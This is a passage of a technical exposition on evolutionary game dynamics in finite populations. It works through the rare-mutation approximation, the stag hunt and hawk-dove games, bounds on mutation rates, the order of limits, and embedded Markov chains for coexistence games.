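The theorem describes a limit and gives no bound on the error at a given mutation rate. Roughly, the approximation requires contests to be much shorter than the wait between mutations. In the three-player example it works well even at $\mu=0.01$. Cooperation accounts for 20.5 per cent of the time spent in homogeneous states, compared with 20 per cent in the limit, and mixed states take up 3.9 per cent of all time. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* includes the common remark that the approximation remains valid well beyond the strict limit. Whether this is true depends on the game, and coexistence games can require mutation rates that are exponentially small in $N$. Few researchers seem to check whether it holds for their game. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* notes that the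 rare-mutation assumption is widespread in work on repeated games and that many of those studies never vary the mutation rate.

$\lambda$ also contains no information about time. Multiplying every fixation probability by one thousandth leaves it unchanged, but the population then needs a thousand times as many mutations before its starting state stops mattering. The fifty-player example is an extreme case, because a 3-player takes over a population of 1-players only about once in 1.2 million attempts. The 92 per cent share of strategy 3 is therefore an average over many millions of mutations. A population that began with everyone playing 1 would almost certainly still be playing 1 after ten thousand mutations.

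A population's mixing time is how long it takes to come close to its stationary distribution, wherever it started. *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics* (2012) compares this with the fixation time, which is how long a population without mutation takes to become uniform. As selection becomes stronger, the two can move in opposite directions. In coordination games, the fixation time falls because contests end quickly, but the mixing time grows because strong selection also defeats nearly all newcomers. In coexistence games, the fixation time grows and the mixing time falls. For rare mutation, Ashcroft and colleagues recommend comparing the fixation time with the time to reach the intermediate distribution, at which the population has become uniform but its state still depends on where it started.

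The theorem usually does not pick a single strategy, because at a fixed population size every homogeneous state normally has a positive long-run frequency. Even strategy 2 in the fifty-player game has a tiny one. To find a single winner, Fudenberg and Imhof (2008) let $N$ grow after $\mu$ has gone to zero and compare how fast the fixation probabilities shrink.

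## The stag hunt: which of two stable conventions prevails

A coordination game with two strategies is the simplest setting in which one strategy prevails as the population grows. The usual example is the stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

| | against a stag hunter | against a hare hunter |
| --- | --- | --- |
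| Stag hunter earns | 5 | 0 |
| Hare hunter earns | 3 | 3 |

Everyone earns 5 if all hunt stag and 3 if all hunt hare, while a hunter who goes after a stag alone gets nothing. Both homogeneous states are Nash equilibria. In a large population, a stag hunter earns more than a hare hunter only when more than 60 per cent of the others hunt stag.

### How population size decides it

Call stag A and hare B. Under the Fermi rule, $\rho_B/\rho_A$ is a product of factors $e^{-\beta(\pi_A(j)-\pi_B(j))}$, one for each mixed state, so the payoff differences in the exponents simply add up. Summed over the mixed states, the payoffs of A come to $\tfrac12[(N-2)a+Nb]$ and those of B to $\tfrac12[Nc+(N-2)d]$. Hence

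$$\frac{\rho_A}{\rho_B}=\exp\!\Big(\beta\Big[\frac N2(a+b-c-d)-a+d\Big]\Big).$$

For the hunt this is $e^{-\beta(N/2+2)}$, and the all-stag share is $\lambda_A=\rho_A/(\rho_A+\rho_B)$. With $\beta=0.1$ the numbers are:

| Players | Lone stag hunter takes over | Lone hare hunter takes over | Time in all-stag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1 in 87 | 1 in 26 | 23% |
| 100 | 1 in 303,000 | 1 in 1,670 | 0.55% |
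| 200 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 1 in 130,000 | 0.004% |

With a hundred players the long-run average payoff is about 3.01, although both conventions are stable and one of them pays 5.

In a large population, the sign of $a+b-c-d$ determines which convention prevails. Against an even mixture of opponents, a stag hunter gets 5 half the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2.5. A hare hunter averages 3, so hare is risk-dominant and prevails. Stag would prevail only if a successful stag hunt yielded more than 6, or if hare yielded less than 2.5.

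The remaining term, $-a+d$, arises because players don't play against themselves. Here it favors hare, and it can reverse the outcome in small populations. If hare's payoff is 2.4, stag is risk-dominant, but a population of fewer than 26 players still spends more than half its time in all-hare. Antal and colleagues give the general threshold, $N^*=2(a-d)/(a+b-c-d)$, and show that the term disappears if players can also play against themselves.

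They also prove that the comparison between A and B does not depend on rare mutation. Under the Fermi rule, A is more abundant than B on average at any mutation rate below one and any positive $\beta$ if and only if

$$a(N-2)+bN>cN+d(N-2).$$

The proof starts from the case of equality. A's payoff lead with $j$ A-players is then exactly B's lead with $j$ B-players, so swapping the names of the strategies leaves the process unchanged, and each must have an average share of one half. Raising $a$ or $b$ from there can only help A. (This settles which strategy is more common. The size of its lead does depend on the mutation rate.)

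The table also shows how fast both takeover probabilities fall. Fudenberg and Imhof worked out the rates for a broad class of imitation rules, and in this game they come from the areas of two triangles. As the share of stag hunters rises from 0 to the tipping point at 60 per cent, their deficit shrinks from 3 to 0, which gives an area of $\tfrac12\times0.6\times3=0.9$. As the share of hare hunters rises from 0 to 40 per cent, which is the same tipping point, their deficit shrinks from 2 to 0, which gives an area of 0.4. For large $N$, $\rho_A$ therefore falls like $e^{-0.9\beta N}/\sqrt N$ and $\rho_B$ like $e^{-0.4\beta N}/\sqrt N$, so the barrier to a takeover grows with the population for both types, but more than twice as fast for stag hunters.

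### Beating chance, being more common and taking nearly all the time

Three properties of a strategy A are distinct but easily confused. The first is that a lone A-player has a greater than $1/N$ chance of taking over the population. The second is that the population spends more time in all-A than in all-B. The third is that the share of time spent in all-A tends to 1 as the population grows.

For the chance of a lone newcomer there is a simple rule when selection is weak. Expanding the fixation formula for small $\beta$ gives

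$$\rho_A\approx\frac1N+\frac{\beta}{N^2}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}(N-j)\,\big(\pi_A(j)-\pi_B(j)\big).$$

A's payoff advantage in the state with $j$ A-players has weight $N-j$, so the states with few A-players matter most. Every attempt by A to take over passes through those states, and most attempts end there. In a large population, the average share of A under these weights is one third. Since the payoff difference is linear in that share, the weighted sum has the same sign as A's advantage when one third of the population plays A. A single A-player is therefore more likely to take over than a neutral mutant if $a+2b>c+2d$. This condition is called the one-third law, and in a coordination game it holds when the tipping point lies below one third. In the ratio $\rho_A/\rho_B$, every mixed state has the same weight, so the average share is one half and the condition is risk dominance.

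Varying the payoff from hare shows how the two criteria come apart (for weak selection and a large population):

| Hare pays | Tipping point | Lone stag hunter beats chance | Lone hare hunter beats chance | More common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | yes | no | stag |
| 2 | 40% | no | no | stag |
| 3 | 60% | no | no | hare |
| 4 | 80% | no | yes | hare |

When the payoff for hunting hare is between 1.67 and 3.33, as it is in the original game, selection opposes both kinds of newcomer, and the more common convention is simply the one that newcomers are less likely to displace. With 20 players and $\beta=0.1$, a lone hare hunter takes over with probability 3.8 per cent, less than the 5 per cent it would have without selection, yet the population spends 77 per cent of its time hunting hare.

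The one-third law also depends on the order of two limits. As *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* points out, selection has to become weak first and the population large afterwards. Suppose hare pays 1, so that stag passes the test easily. With 20 players and $\beta=0.1$, a lone stag hunter takes over 6.5 per cent of the time, a little better than chance. With a thousand players and the same $\beta$, this happens once in 2.6 million attempts, far worse than one in a thousand. All-stag still takes practically all of the time, because a lone hare hunter's chance is smaller again by a factor of about $10^{65}$. Beating chance is therefore not necessary for prevailing in the long run. (The same work suggests that no similar rule may hold when the size of the population itself fluctuates.)

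In the original game with a hundred players, hare is more common than stag at every $\beta>0$, but the margin can be too small to say that the hare convention prevails. At $\beta=0.001$, the all-stag share is 48.7 per cent. The all-hare share approaches 1 only when $\beta N$ becomes large.

In a population of local groups that rarely exchange members, risk dominance matters for the newcomer too. Lessard shows that when migration is very rare and uniform, a mutant strategy's chance of taking over the whole population exceeds its initial frequency if the strategy is risk-dominant in the payoffs averaged over all groups. Each group then nearly always contains a single strategy, and a strategy spreads when a migrant takes over another group. Whether it gains or loses groups depends on whether its migrants are more likely to take over a group than its rival's migrants are.

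### When the rule of imitation changes the winner

Risk dominance came out of the Fermi calculation because payoff differences add up in the exponent. In the Moran process with the usual fitness, $\rho_A/\rho_B$ is a product of fitness ratios, which amounts to adding up logarithms. Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues (2006), in *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation*, worked this out for fitness equal to payoff ($\beta=1$). In a coordination game, as $N$ grows, $\lambda_A$ tends to 1 if

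$$\int_0^1\ln\big[b+(a-b)x\big]\,dx>\int_0^1\ln\big[d+(c-d)x\big]\,dx,$$

and to 0 if the inequality goes the other way. Here $x$ is the share of A-players.

If two strategies have the same average payoff over all population mixtures, the one whose payoff varies less has the higher average log payoff. Stag's payoff ranges from 0 to 5, while hare's is constant.

At $\beta=1$ a lone stag hunter would have fitness zero and could never reproduce, so the hunt needs a positive baseline fitness. Setting $\beta=\tfrac12$ provides one, because fitness is then proportional to $1+\pi$. If hare again yields 2.4, stag is risk-dominant and also yields more when everyone chooses it. But the average logarithm of $1+\pi$ is 1.15 for stag and 1.22 for hare, so hare wins in the Moran process. With a hundred players, the all-stag share is 0.03 per cent in that process and 98 per cent under the Fermi rule with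 the same $\beta$.

Fudenberg and colleagues give an example that needs no baseline. Strategy A earns 16 against itself and 8 against B, while B earns 1 against A and 24 against itself. Everyone earns more when all play B, and B is risk-dominant because its payoffs sum to 25 and A's to 24. In the limit, however, the population spends all its time playing A.

The two processes agree under weak selection, because $\ln(1+\beta x)$ is close to $\beta x$ when $\beta$ is small, and they always agree with exponential fitness. The disagreement thus comes from how payoffs translate into reproduction or copying, and Fudenberg and Imhof give a test that covers all such translations. The test averages, over all mixtures of the two strategies, the logarithm of the odds that A gains rather than loses a player at the next change. If the average is positive, the share of time the population spends in all-A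 approaches one as the population grows. If it is negative, the share spent in all-B does.

Which convention prevails can depend on small differences in how players imitate each other. Sandholm's *Revision Protocols, Orders of Limits, and Stochastic Stability* compares two imitation rules in a game where the safe strategy always pays 2 and the risky one pays from 1 to 3, depending on how many others use it. Under the first rule, players copy someone with a probability that increases with that person's payoff. Under the second, they abandon their own strategy with a probability that increases with their dissatisfaction. In a large population both rules lead to the same differential equation, so over any fixed period their behaviour is practically indistinguishable. In the very long run, however, the first rule selects the safe strategy and the second selects the risky one, which pays more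 when everyone uses it. The long-run outcomes can differ because the differential equation depends on differences between transition probabilities, while the stationary distribution depends on their ratios.

In Sandholm's game neither strategy is risk-dominant, since both earn an average of 2 against an even mixture, so a small effect is enough to decide which prevails. He notes that the same reversal occurs in any nearby game. The outcome of the stag hunt with a hare payoff of 3 is less easily changed, but a prediction that the risk-dominant convention will prevail should still state the imitation rule behind it. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* finds that in games with more than two players, two strategies and rare mutation, the more common strategy may change as selection becomes stronger, and that the ranking is also sensitive to the imitation function.

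### Counting mistakes

In the older model of Mailath and colleagues, players switch to a lower-paying strategy only through mutations, which are usually read as mistakes or experiments. Suppose a hundred players hunt hare and one of them tries stag. That hunter earns nothing and goes back to hare, and nobody else has a reason to follow. Ten or even fifty stag hunters would also go back to hare. Stag becomes the better choice only when about 60 players try it at the same time, and then the rest switch too. About 40 simultaneous mutations are enough to leave the all-stag state.

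If each player makes a mistake with probability $\mu$ per period, the population leaves all-hare with a probability of order $\mu^{60}$ and all-stag with a probability of order $\mu^{40}$. The ratio of time in all-stag to time in all-hare is therefore of order $\mu^{20}$, which goes to zero with $\mu$. So taking $\mu$ to zero selects all-hare at a fixed population size, without a second limit.

Under imitation, the probabilities of leaving all-stag and all-hare are both proportional to $\mu$, so their ratio does not depend on $\mu$. With a hundred players and $\beta=0.1$, the odds against all-stag are 181 to 1, however rare mutation becomes. Only a larger population or stronger selection can raise these odds.

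Mistake counting depends only on where the tipping point is, while imitation also depends on how much better or worse each strategy does on either side of it. The two approaches agree in the stag hunt because the payoffs are linear, so the strategy that does better over the wider range of population states also has the larger maximum payoff advantage. According to Sandholm, every noisy best-reply rule in his class selects the risk-dominant convention when payoffs are linear.

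If payoffs are not linear, mistake counting and a rule that responds smoothly to payoff differences can select different conventions. In a version of the hunt that he studies, hare yields 2 and stag yields $sx^2$, where $x$ is the share of stag hunters. At $s=7$ the tipping point is at 53 per cent, so mistake counting selects hare. The smooth rule selects stag because the average payoff from stag over all values of $x$ is $7/3$, which is more than 2. The Fermi imitation rule compares the same averages and also selects stag.

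### Can different mistake rates reverse the result?

The analysis so far assumes that mistakes are equally likely in both conventions. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, examined what happens when the rates differ. For example, someone who experiments in the hope of a better outcome has much less reason to do so when everyone already hunts stag than when everyone hunts hare.

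Their example has different payoffs but the same tipping point, at 60 per cent. Suppose mistakes have probability $\mu$ on the hare side of the tipping point and $\mu^\alpha$ on the stag side. The probability of leaving all-hare is still of order $\mu^{60}$, but the probability of leaving all-stag is now of order $\mu^{40\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is greater than $3/2$, all-stag becomes the harder state to leave, and the population spends all its time there in the limit as $\mu$ goes to zero. If hare hunters err once in a hundred decisions, for example, this condition requires stag hunters to err less than once in a thousand.

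The general theorem covers any finite Markov process without mutation and almost any way of adding mutations to it. Every stationary distribution of the original process is the limit of the stationary distributions with mutation, for some choice of mutation rates that all go to zero. In a coordination game, suitably chosen rates can therefore select either convention or divide the time between them in any proportion. Bergin and Lipman conclude that small mutation rates narrow down the prediction only when combined with restrictions on how the rates vary between states. These restrictions need a justification.

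If the mistake rates differ only by a fixed ratio, mistake counting is unaffected, since the powers of $\mu$ remain 60 and 40. The theorem requires rates that go to zero at different speeds. In 2002, Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull gave a reason why the speeds might be the same. In their model, players can make mistakes less likely by taking more care, which requires effort. Mistakes are rarer where they would do more damage, but as the effort required becomes small, all mistake probabilities still go to zero at the same speed, under regularity conditions on how effort depends on care. The risk-dominant convention then prevails as before.

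How convincing this is depends on what a mutation represents. If it is a slip, it lowers a player's payoff by 2 when everyone hunts stag (3 instead of 5) and by 3 when everyone hunts hare (0 instead of 3). Players who take more care when they have more to lose would therefore slip less often in the hare convention, making it even more secure. If mutations are deliberate experiments, the argument about satisfied stag hunters has force, and modeling careful execution does not refute it.

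Imitation models are more exposed to the objection because a single mutant can start a takeover, so for any $\alpha$ above 1 the share of time spent at all-stag approaches one as $\mu$ goes to zero. Even a fixed ratio of mutation rates matters at a given population size. With 20 players, the population spends half its time at all-stag if hare hunters mutate 3.3 times as often as stag hunters. With 100 players, the ratio must be 181. But the required ratio grows exponentially with $N$, so, as Fudenberg and colleagues observe, the payoffs outweigh any fixed ratio once the population is large enough.

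Another possible reply is to do without mutations. Sandholm's paper on committed agents adds at least one player per strategy who never switches, so there is always someone to copy and the population can move between conventions by imitation alone. If the number of committed players stays fixed while the population grows, the test based on average log-odds still predicts the winner in a coordination game, whether there are one or five committed stag hunters. This removes the dependence on mutation rates, but only for large populations, and it requires accepting the assumption that committed players exist.

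The objection has also had some effect on evolutionary biology. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, re-examined two well-known results, one on reciprocity in repeated games and one on costly punishment. When they replaced uniform mutation with other plausible schemes, both results shifted towards less cooperation.

### How long the wait is

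A long-run share of 0.55 per cent is a poor guide to the behaviour of a population that will not exist long enough to reach it. Suppose each of a hundred hunters reconsiders once a day on average, and one decision in ten thousand is a random draw. Half of these draws change nothing, so in a uniform population a random switch to the other strategy occurs about every 200 days. At $\beta=0.1$, a population that hunts stag needs 1,670 such switches on average before hare takes over, which takes about 900 years. One that hunts hare needs 303,000 before stag takes over, which takes about 166,000 years. A population that starts by hunting stag will therefore very probably still hunt it after a century, despite the long-run odds of 181 to 1 against stag.

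In the mistake-counting model the waits are far longer. Even if each hunter has a one-in-ten chance of erring on any given day, 40 or more of the hundred err on the same day only about once in 900 billion years. This assumes that everybody readjusts daily. With slower adjustment, mistakes can accumulate and the wait is shorter. An error rate of one in ten is too high for the limit of rare mistakes to be a good approximation, and rarer mistakes make the wait even longer.

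The economist Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that the problem can largely disappear when people interact only with their neighbours. Suppose the hundred hunters stand in a circle and each chooses a best reply to the two players next to them. Everyone hunts stag until two neighbours switch to hare by mistake. Each of the two now has one neighbour hunting stag and one hunting hare, so hunting stag would yield an average of 2.5, which is less than hare yields, and they stay with hare. The stag hunters on either side of the pair are in the same position and switch as well. Hare spreads by one player in each direction per round, and after 49 rounds nobody hunts stag. If players err one time in ten, a suitable pair of mistakes occurs within a day or two, compared with the 900 billion years above.

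With local interaction, the number of mistakes needed to reach the hare convention no longer grows with the population, because a hunter with one neighbour of each kind prefers hare, which is risk dominance on a local scale. Stag cannot spread in the same way. The hunters at the ends of a block of stag hunters each have only one stag-hunting neighbour, so they switch to hare and the block shrinks from both sides. Local interaction therefore speeds up the arrival of the risk-dominant convention and makes it harder to leave.

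The result is similar if the hunters on the circle copy a random neighbour by the Fermi rule instead of choosing best replies, with each player's payoff averaged over its two neighbours. Starting from a single mutant, the hare hunters form one unbroken block, and only the players at its edges can change. A hare hunter at the edge earns 3 and the stag hunter next to it earns 2.5, until only one stag hunter is left, who earns 0. The payoff differences over all block sizes add up to $N/2+2$ in favour of hare, as in the well-mixed population, so the limit distribution is the same and all-stag again has probability 0.55 per cent.

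Takeovers are much more likely on the circle. A hare hunter doesn't have to get past a tipping point, because its block has the advantage from the start. With $\beta=0.1$ it takes over about one time in 20, however large the circle is, compared with one time in 1,670 in the well-mixed case. A lone stag hunter's chance also improves, from one in 303,000 to about one in 3,700. The spread is slow because only the edges of a block move, so mutation has to be rarer than in the well-mixed case for one contest to finish before the next begins.

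## The hawk–dove game: when coexistence breaks the approximation

In the stag hunt, selection pushes a mixed population towards one convention, which helps contests end soon. In a coexistence game, selection keeps the population mixed, which prolongs contests. The standard example is the hawk–dove game, in which two animals compete for a resource worth 2. Two hawks fight until one is injured and loses 4, while doves retreat from hawks and share with other doves.

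| | against a hawk | against a dove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hawk earns | −1 | 2 |
| Dove earns | 0 | 1 |

A lone dove among hawks earns 0, while the hawks average about −1. A lone hawk among doves earns 2, while the doves average about 1. Each type earns more than the other when it is rare, and in a large population the two earn the same when half the players are hawks. Selection therefore pushes the population away from both homogeneous states, and it can return to one only if chance outweighs selection for long enough to eliminate a type. If that takes longer than the next mutation takes to appear, the population no longer spends most of its time in a homogeneous state.

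### How long a mixture lasts

Only payoff differences matter under the Fermi rule, so the calculations can use a simpler game in which each player earns 1 against the other type and 0 against its own. With $j$ A-players, A's lead is $(N-2j)/(N-1)$, which differs from the hawks' lead in the table by only $2/(N-1)$.

In a population of 100 players with $\beta=1$, a single newcomer's type dies out early 38 per cent of the time. Otherwise it grows to about 50 players and then fluctuates around that number, with a standard deviation of about 7. Without further mutation, the population takes 6.5 trillion steps on average to become uniform again. If each player reconsiders once a day, that is almost 180 million years. Without selection, the average is 1,035 steps, or about ten days.

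The fixation probability does not reveal this. The newcomer eventually takes over with probability 0.31, far above the neutral 0.01. Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, found the same combination in the Moran process, where in some coexistence games a newcomer's chance of taking over stays well above zero however large the population is, although the takeover time grows exponentially with $N$. They also proved that in any given game, successful takeovers by A and by B take the same time on average.

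Simulation is a poor way to find such times because the runs take exponentially long. Ashcroft and colleagues instead compute the whole distribution of fixation times from the eigenvalues of the transition matrix, and the computational effort grows only as $N^3$. In their coexistence example, the distribution is broad and skewed, so the mean describes it poorly.

The mean fixation time can also grow more slowly than exponentially in $N$. In *Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection* (2017), players on a ring interact only with their neighbours, and for some coexistence payoffs the mean fixation time grows only as $N^3$.

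### Two bounds on the mutation rate

In *How small are small mutation rates?*, Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011) worked out how small $\mu$ must be for the limit distribution to be a good approximation in games with two strategies. In their version of the Fermi process, every mutation switches the player to the other strategy, so their $\mu$ corresponds to half the $\mu$ of the earlier examples. The numbers from here on use their convention.

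They measure the error by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

$$d=\frac12\sum_{j=0}^{N}\big|p_j(\mu)-p_j(0)\big|,$$

where $p_j(0)$ is the limit as $\mu\to0$. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. In the three-player prisoner's dilemma at a mutation rate of 0.01, the four shares differ from their limits by 7.8 points in total, so $d$ is 3.9 per cent.

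For small $\mu$, they expand each stationary probability to first order, $p_j(\mu)\approx p_j(0)+p_j'(0)\,\mu$. In a mixed state the first term is zero, and the second follows from the balance of flows. An all-B population gains its first A-player with probability $\mu$ per step, and going up the chain from there gives

$$p_j(\mu)\approx\mu\,\lambda_B\,\frac{1}{T_j^-}\prod_{i=1}^{j-1}\frac{T_i^+}{T_i^-}\qquad(0<j<N),$$

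with the transition probabilities taken at $\mu=0$. Under the Fermi rule, each factor in the product is $e^{\beta(\pi_A(i)-\pi_B(i))}$. The product is therefore the exponential of $\beta$ times A's accumulated lead, the sum of its payoff differences over all the states the population has passed through.

Here B denotes the strategy with the larger share in the limit. If B dominates A, the accumulated lead falls from the start. In a coordination game it falls until the tipping point, then rises, but ends at or below zero. In both cases the product stays below a fixed bound, so the probability of each mixed state is at most a constant times $\mu N^2/[j(N-j)]$. The sum of these bounds over $j$ is of order $\mu N\ln N$. A mutation rate well below $1/(N\ln N)$ is therefore sufficient for every two-strategy game except a coexistence game, provided $N$ is large compared with $\beta$ times the payoffs.

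In a coexistence game, the accumulated lead rises until the population reaches the mixture, and the sum is exponentially large in $N$. Wu and colleagues conclude that $\mu$ must be below order $e^{-N}/\sqrt N$ for the approximation to hold. This is a necessary condition, unlike the sufficient condition for the other games.

Wu and colleagues' formal proof of the necessary condition has a gap. It shows that an upper bound on the distance grows exponentially, but the distance itself could still be small. The conclusion still holds, because the limit distribution gives mixed states no weight, so the distance is at least the share of time the population spends in them. That share does grow exponentially, as they note in their discussion.

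Earlier work had used the stricter rule $\mu N^2\ll1$ for games without coexistence. The difference is easiest to see without selection, where a successful takeover needs on the order of $N^2$ steps, but only one mutant in $N$ succeeds and most of the others disappear quickly. The average length of a contest, including the failed ones, is therefore of order $N\ln N$, and this average determines the share of time the population spends mixed.

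The bounds also hold for other imitation rules if the chance of copying rises smoothly with the payoff difference, and for the Moran process if fitness rises smoothly with payoff. No theorem covers games with more strategies, but Wu and colleagues "optimistically speculate" that the milder bound is enough if no mixture of any number of strategies is stable. According to *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*, a stricter bound is also needed when two separate populations stabilize each other at mixtures.

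### What the exponent depends on

The expression $e^{-N}/\sqrt N$ describes how the bound scales and should not be used to calculate a mutation rate. Wu and colleagues set $\beta=1$ and treat the payoffs as being of order one, so the number multiplying $N$ in the exponent drops out. It comes from two triangles, as in the stag hunt. As the share of A-players rises from zero to the mixture, A's lead shrinks from $b-d$ to nothing, and as the share of B-players rises from zero to the mixture, B's lead shrinks from $c-a$ to nothing. The areas are

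$$\frac{(b-d)^2}{2(b-d+c-a)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{(c-a)^2}{2(b-d+c-a)}.$$

The population leaves the mixture mostly on the side with the smaller area, $S$. The mixed share grows like $\mu\sqrt N\,e^{\beta NS}$. In the simple game both areas are $1/4$, so the exponential factor is about $e^{25}$ for a hundred players at $\beta=1$.

A population loses an uneven mixture much more easily than an even one. If the value of the resource rises from 2 to 3 and the cost of injury stays at 4, hawks earn −0.5 against hawks and 3 against doves, doves earn 0 and 1.5, and the mixture has 75 per cent hawks. The smaller area falls to $1/16$ because doves have only a small advantage among hawks and lose it once they make up a quarter of the population. For a hundred players at $\beta=1$, the mixed share is about $56{,}000\,\mu$ when $\mu$ is small. Keeping it below 1 per cent requires a mutation rate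 below about $1.8\times10^{-7}$, which is low but far higher than $e^{-100}$.

If $N\beta$ stays of order one as the population grows, the exponential is a constant and the bound reverts to $1/(N\ln N)$ for coexistence games too. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) treats selection of order $1/N$ as the most relevant limit in biology, since evolutionary change usually involves small differences in fitness.

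### A hundred players, with and without selection

Without selection, each transition probability is $T_j^\pm=j(N-j)/(2N^2)$ and both homogeneous states have a share of one half. The first-order formula then gives

$$\text{mixed share}\approx\mu\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\frac{N^2}{j(N-j)}=2N\,H_{N-1}\,\mu,$$

where $H_{N-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{N-1}$ is the harmonic number. For a hundred players $H_{99}\approx5.18$, so the mixed share is about $1{,}035\,\mu$. To keep it under 1 per cent, $\mu$ has to be below $9.7\times10^{-6}$, or about one in 100,000. (The bound that Wu and colleagues prove for this case is four times stricter than necessary, because they replace several terms by larger ones along the way.)

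Now add selection with the payoffs 0 and 1. A's accumulated lead over the first $j$ mixed states is $j(N-1-j)/(N-1)$. It is zero over the whole chain, so both homogeneous states still have a share of one half. Putting this into the first-order formula and using the symmetry between A and B gives

$$\text{mixed share}\approx\mu\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\frac{N^2}{j(N-j)}\;e^{\beta j(N-1-j)/(N-1)}.$$

At $\beta=1$ and $N=100$, the exponential peaks at $5.6\times10^{10}$ near the even mixture, and the sum is $4.0\times10^{12}$. Meeting the same 1 per cent target now requires a mutation rate of $2.5\times10^{-15}$. At $\beta=0.1$ the sum is about 3,800, and a mutation rate of $2.6\times10^{-6}$ is enough.

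Highest mutation rate that keeps the mixed share under 1 per cent:

| Players | No selection | Payoffs 0 and 1, $\beta=1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | $7.0\times10^{-5}$ | $2.4\times10^{-6}$ |
| 50 | $2.2\times10^{-5}$ | $9.2\times10^{-10}$ |
| 100 | $9.7\times10^{-6}$ | $2.5\times10^{-15}$ |
| 200 | $4.3\times10^{-6}$ | $2.5\times10^{-26}$ |

Doubling the population from 100 to 200 roughly halves the permissible rate without selection and divides it by a hundred billion with selection.

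### The order of limits

Suppose the mutation rate is fixed at one in a hundred million, still with payoffs 0 and 1 and $\beta=1$. A population of 20 spends 0.004 per cent of its time in mixed states, a population of 50 spends 10 per cent, and a population of 100 spends 99.998 per cent. The share reaches half at about 58 players. Whether the reduced chain applies therefore depends on population size as well as the mutation rate.

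Two waiting times are in competition. A homogeneous state lasts until a mutant establishes itself, which takes a time proportional to $1/\mu$. A mixture lasts for a time that grows exponentially with $N$ but has a limit as $\mu\to0$. If we fix the population size and let $\mu$ go to zero, the stay in homogeneous states eventually becomes the longer one. If we fix $\mu$ and let the population grow, the stay in the mixture does. The economists Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson pointed out this dependence on the order of limits, and Sandholm's paper on committed agents states it in terms of one function of the share $x$ of A-players:

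$$J(x)=\int_0^x\ln\frac{r_{BA}(y)}{r_{AB}(y)}\,dy.$$

$r_{BA}(y)$ is the probability that a B-player copies an A-player it has picked as a role model when a share $y$ of the population plays A, and $r_{AB}(y)$ is the probability that an A-player copies a B-player it has picked. $J(1)$ is the average log-odds from the stag hunt, and its sign again determines which homogeneous state is selected when $\mu$ goes to zero first. When $N$ goes to infinity first, the weight concentrates on the mixture or homogeneous state where $J$ is highest.

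In the version of hawk–dove with a resource worth 3, $J(x)=\beta(1.5x-x^2)$, where $x$ is the share of hawks. This rises from 0 to $0.5625\beta$ at 75 per cent hawks, then falls to $0.5\beta$ when everyone is a hawk. Taking $N$ to infinity first selects the mixture, where players average 0.375, while taking $\mu$ to zero first selects all-hawk, where everyone earns −0.5 and any single player would do better as a dove. With a hundred players and $\beta=1$, either prediction can be nearly right, depending on $\mu$. The population spends over 99.9 per cent of its time in all-hawk at $\mu=10^{-8}$, and about 98 per cent in mixed states at $\mu=10^{-3}$.

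Binmore and Samuelson argued that economists should normally take the large-population limit first, because people experiment and make mistakes too often to treat these events as vanishingly rare. In biology, genetic mutations may be rare enough to justify taking $\mu$ to zero first. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) uses this justification, calling the limit biologically plausible because genetic mutations are rare compared with selection and drift.

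That division leaves out population size and selection intensity, though it is a reasonable first guess. With a hundred organisms and strong selection for coexistence, even one mutation in a hundred million reproductions is too many for the approximation to hold. Biologists who take $\mu$ to zero first usually also need weak selection or a game without coexistence. Conversely, a group of 20 people who pay little attention to payoff differences can be uniform most of the time even though its members experiment. At $\beta=0.1$ and one experiment in 10,000 decisions, the simple game has a mixed share of only about 2 per cent.

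The two orders of limits give different results because imitation, unlike best reply, cannot bring back a strategy that nobody uses. *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability* (Sandholm, 2010) proves that under noisy best-response rules both orders give the same result, as does taking the two limits simultaneously. Under imitation, two committed agents, one who always plays hawk and one who always plays dove, are enough to make both orders select the mixture.

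The mutation rate may also fall over time, for instance because players experiment less as they gain experience. *On the occupation measure of evolution models with vanishing mutations* (2026) shows that if the rate falls in a controlled way, the share of time spent in each state converges, along almost every history, to a specific stationary distribution of the limiting chain. A rate that falls too fast produces only finitely many mutations, so an imitating population eventually stays in one homogeneous state forever. Because population size is fixed, this setting resembles taking $\mu$ to zero first.

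### Adding mixtures to the reduced chain

With two strategies, one can compute the long-run shares in a coexistence game by solving the full chain directly. With many strategies, the full chain becomes too large. *Part II. Our first agent-based evolutionary model* gives the number of states as $\binom{N+K-1}{K-1}$, which is about $2.4\times10^{18}$ for a hundred players and 16 strategies. *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Collective Action with Signaling for a Quorum* uses the rare-mutation limit for its 16 strategies because the reduced chain has only 16 states. If some pair of those strategies coexists, the reduced chain may be badly wrong, and the full chain is still too large to solve.

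In 2017 Vítor Vasconcelos, Fernando Santos, Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco proposed an intermediate method called hierarchically embedded Markov chains. It gives a series of approximations that can include stable mixtures alongside the homogeneous states, by treating a long-lived mixture as another state in which the population can stay.

The simple game with a hundred players and $\beta=1$ shows how this works. The enlarged chain has three states: all-A, all-B and the mixture. From either homogeneous state, a mutant appears with probability $\mu$ per step and establishes a mixture with probability 0.62. The mixture lasts 6.5 trillion steps on average and then ends in all-A or all-B with equal probability. Balancing the flows gives

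$$\frac{\text{time in the mixture}}{\text{time in homogeneous states}}\approx0.62\,\mu\times6.5\times10^{12}\approx4.0\times10^{12}\,\mu,$$

which agrees with the result from the full stationary distribution. The two shares are equal at $\mu\approx2.5\times10^{-13}$. The three-state chain remains accurate at higher rates, where the chain with two homogeneous states fails.

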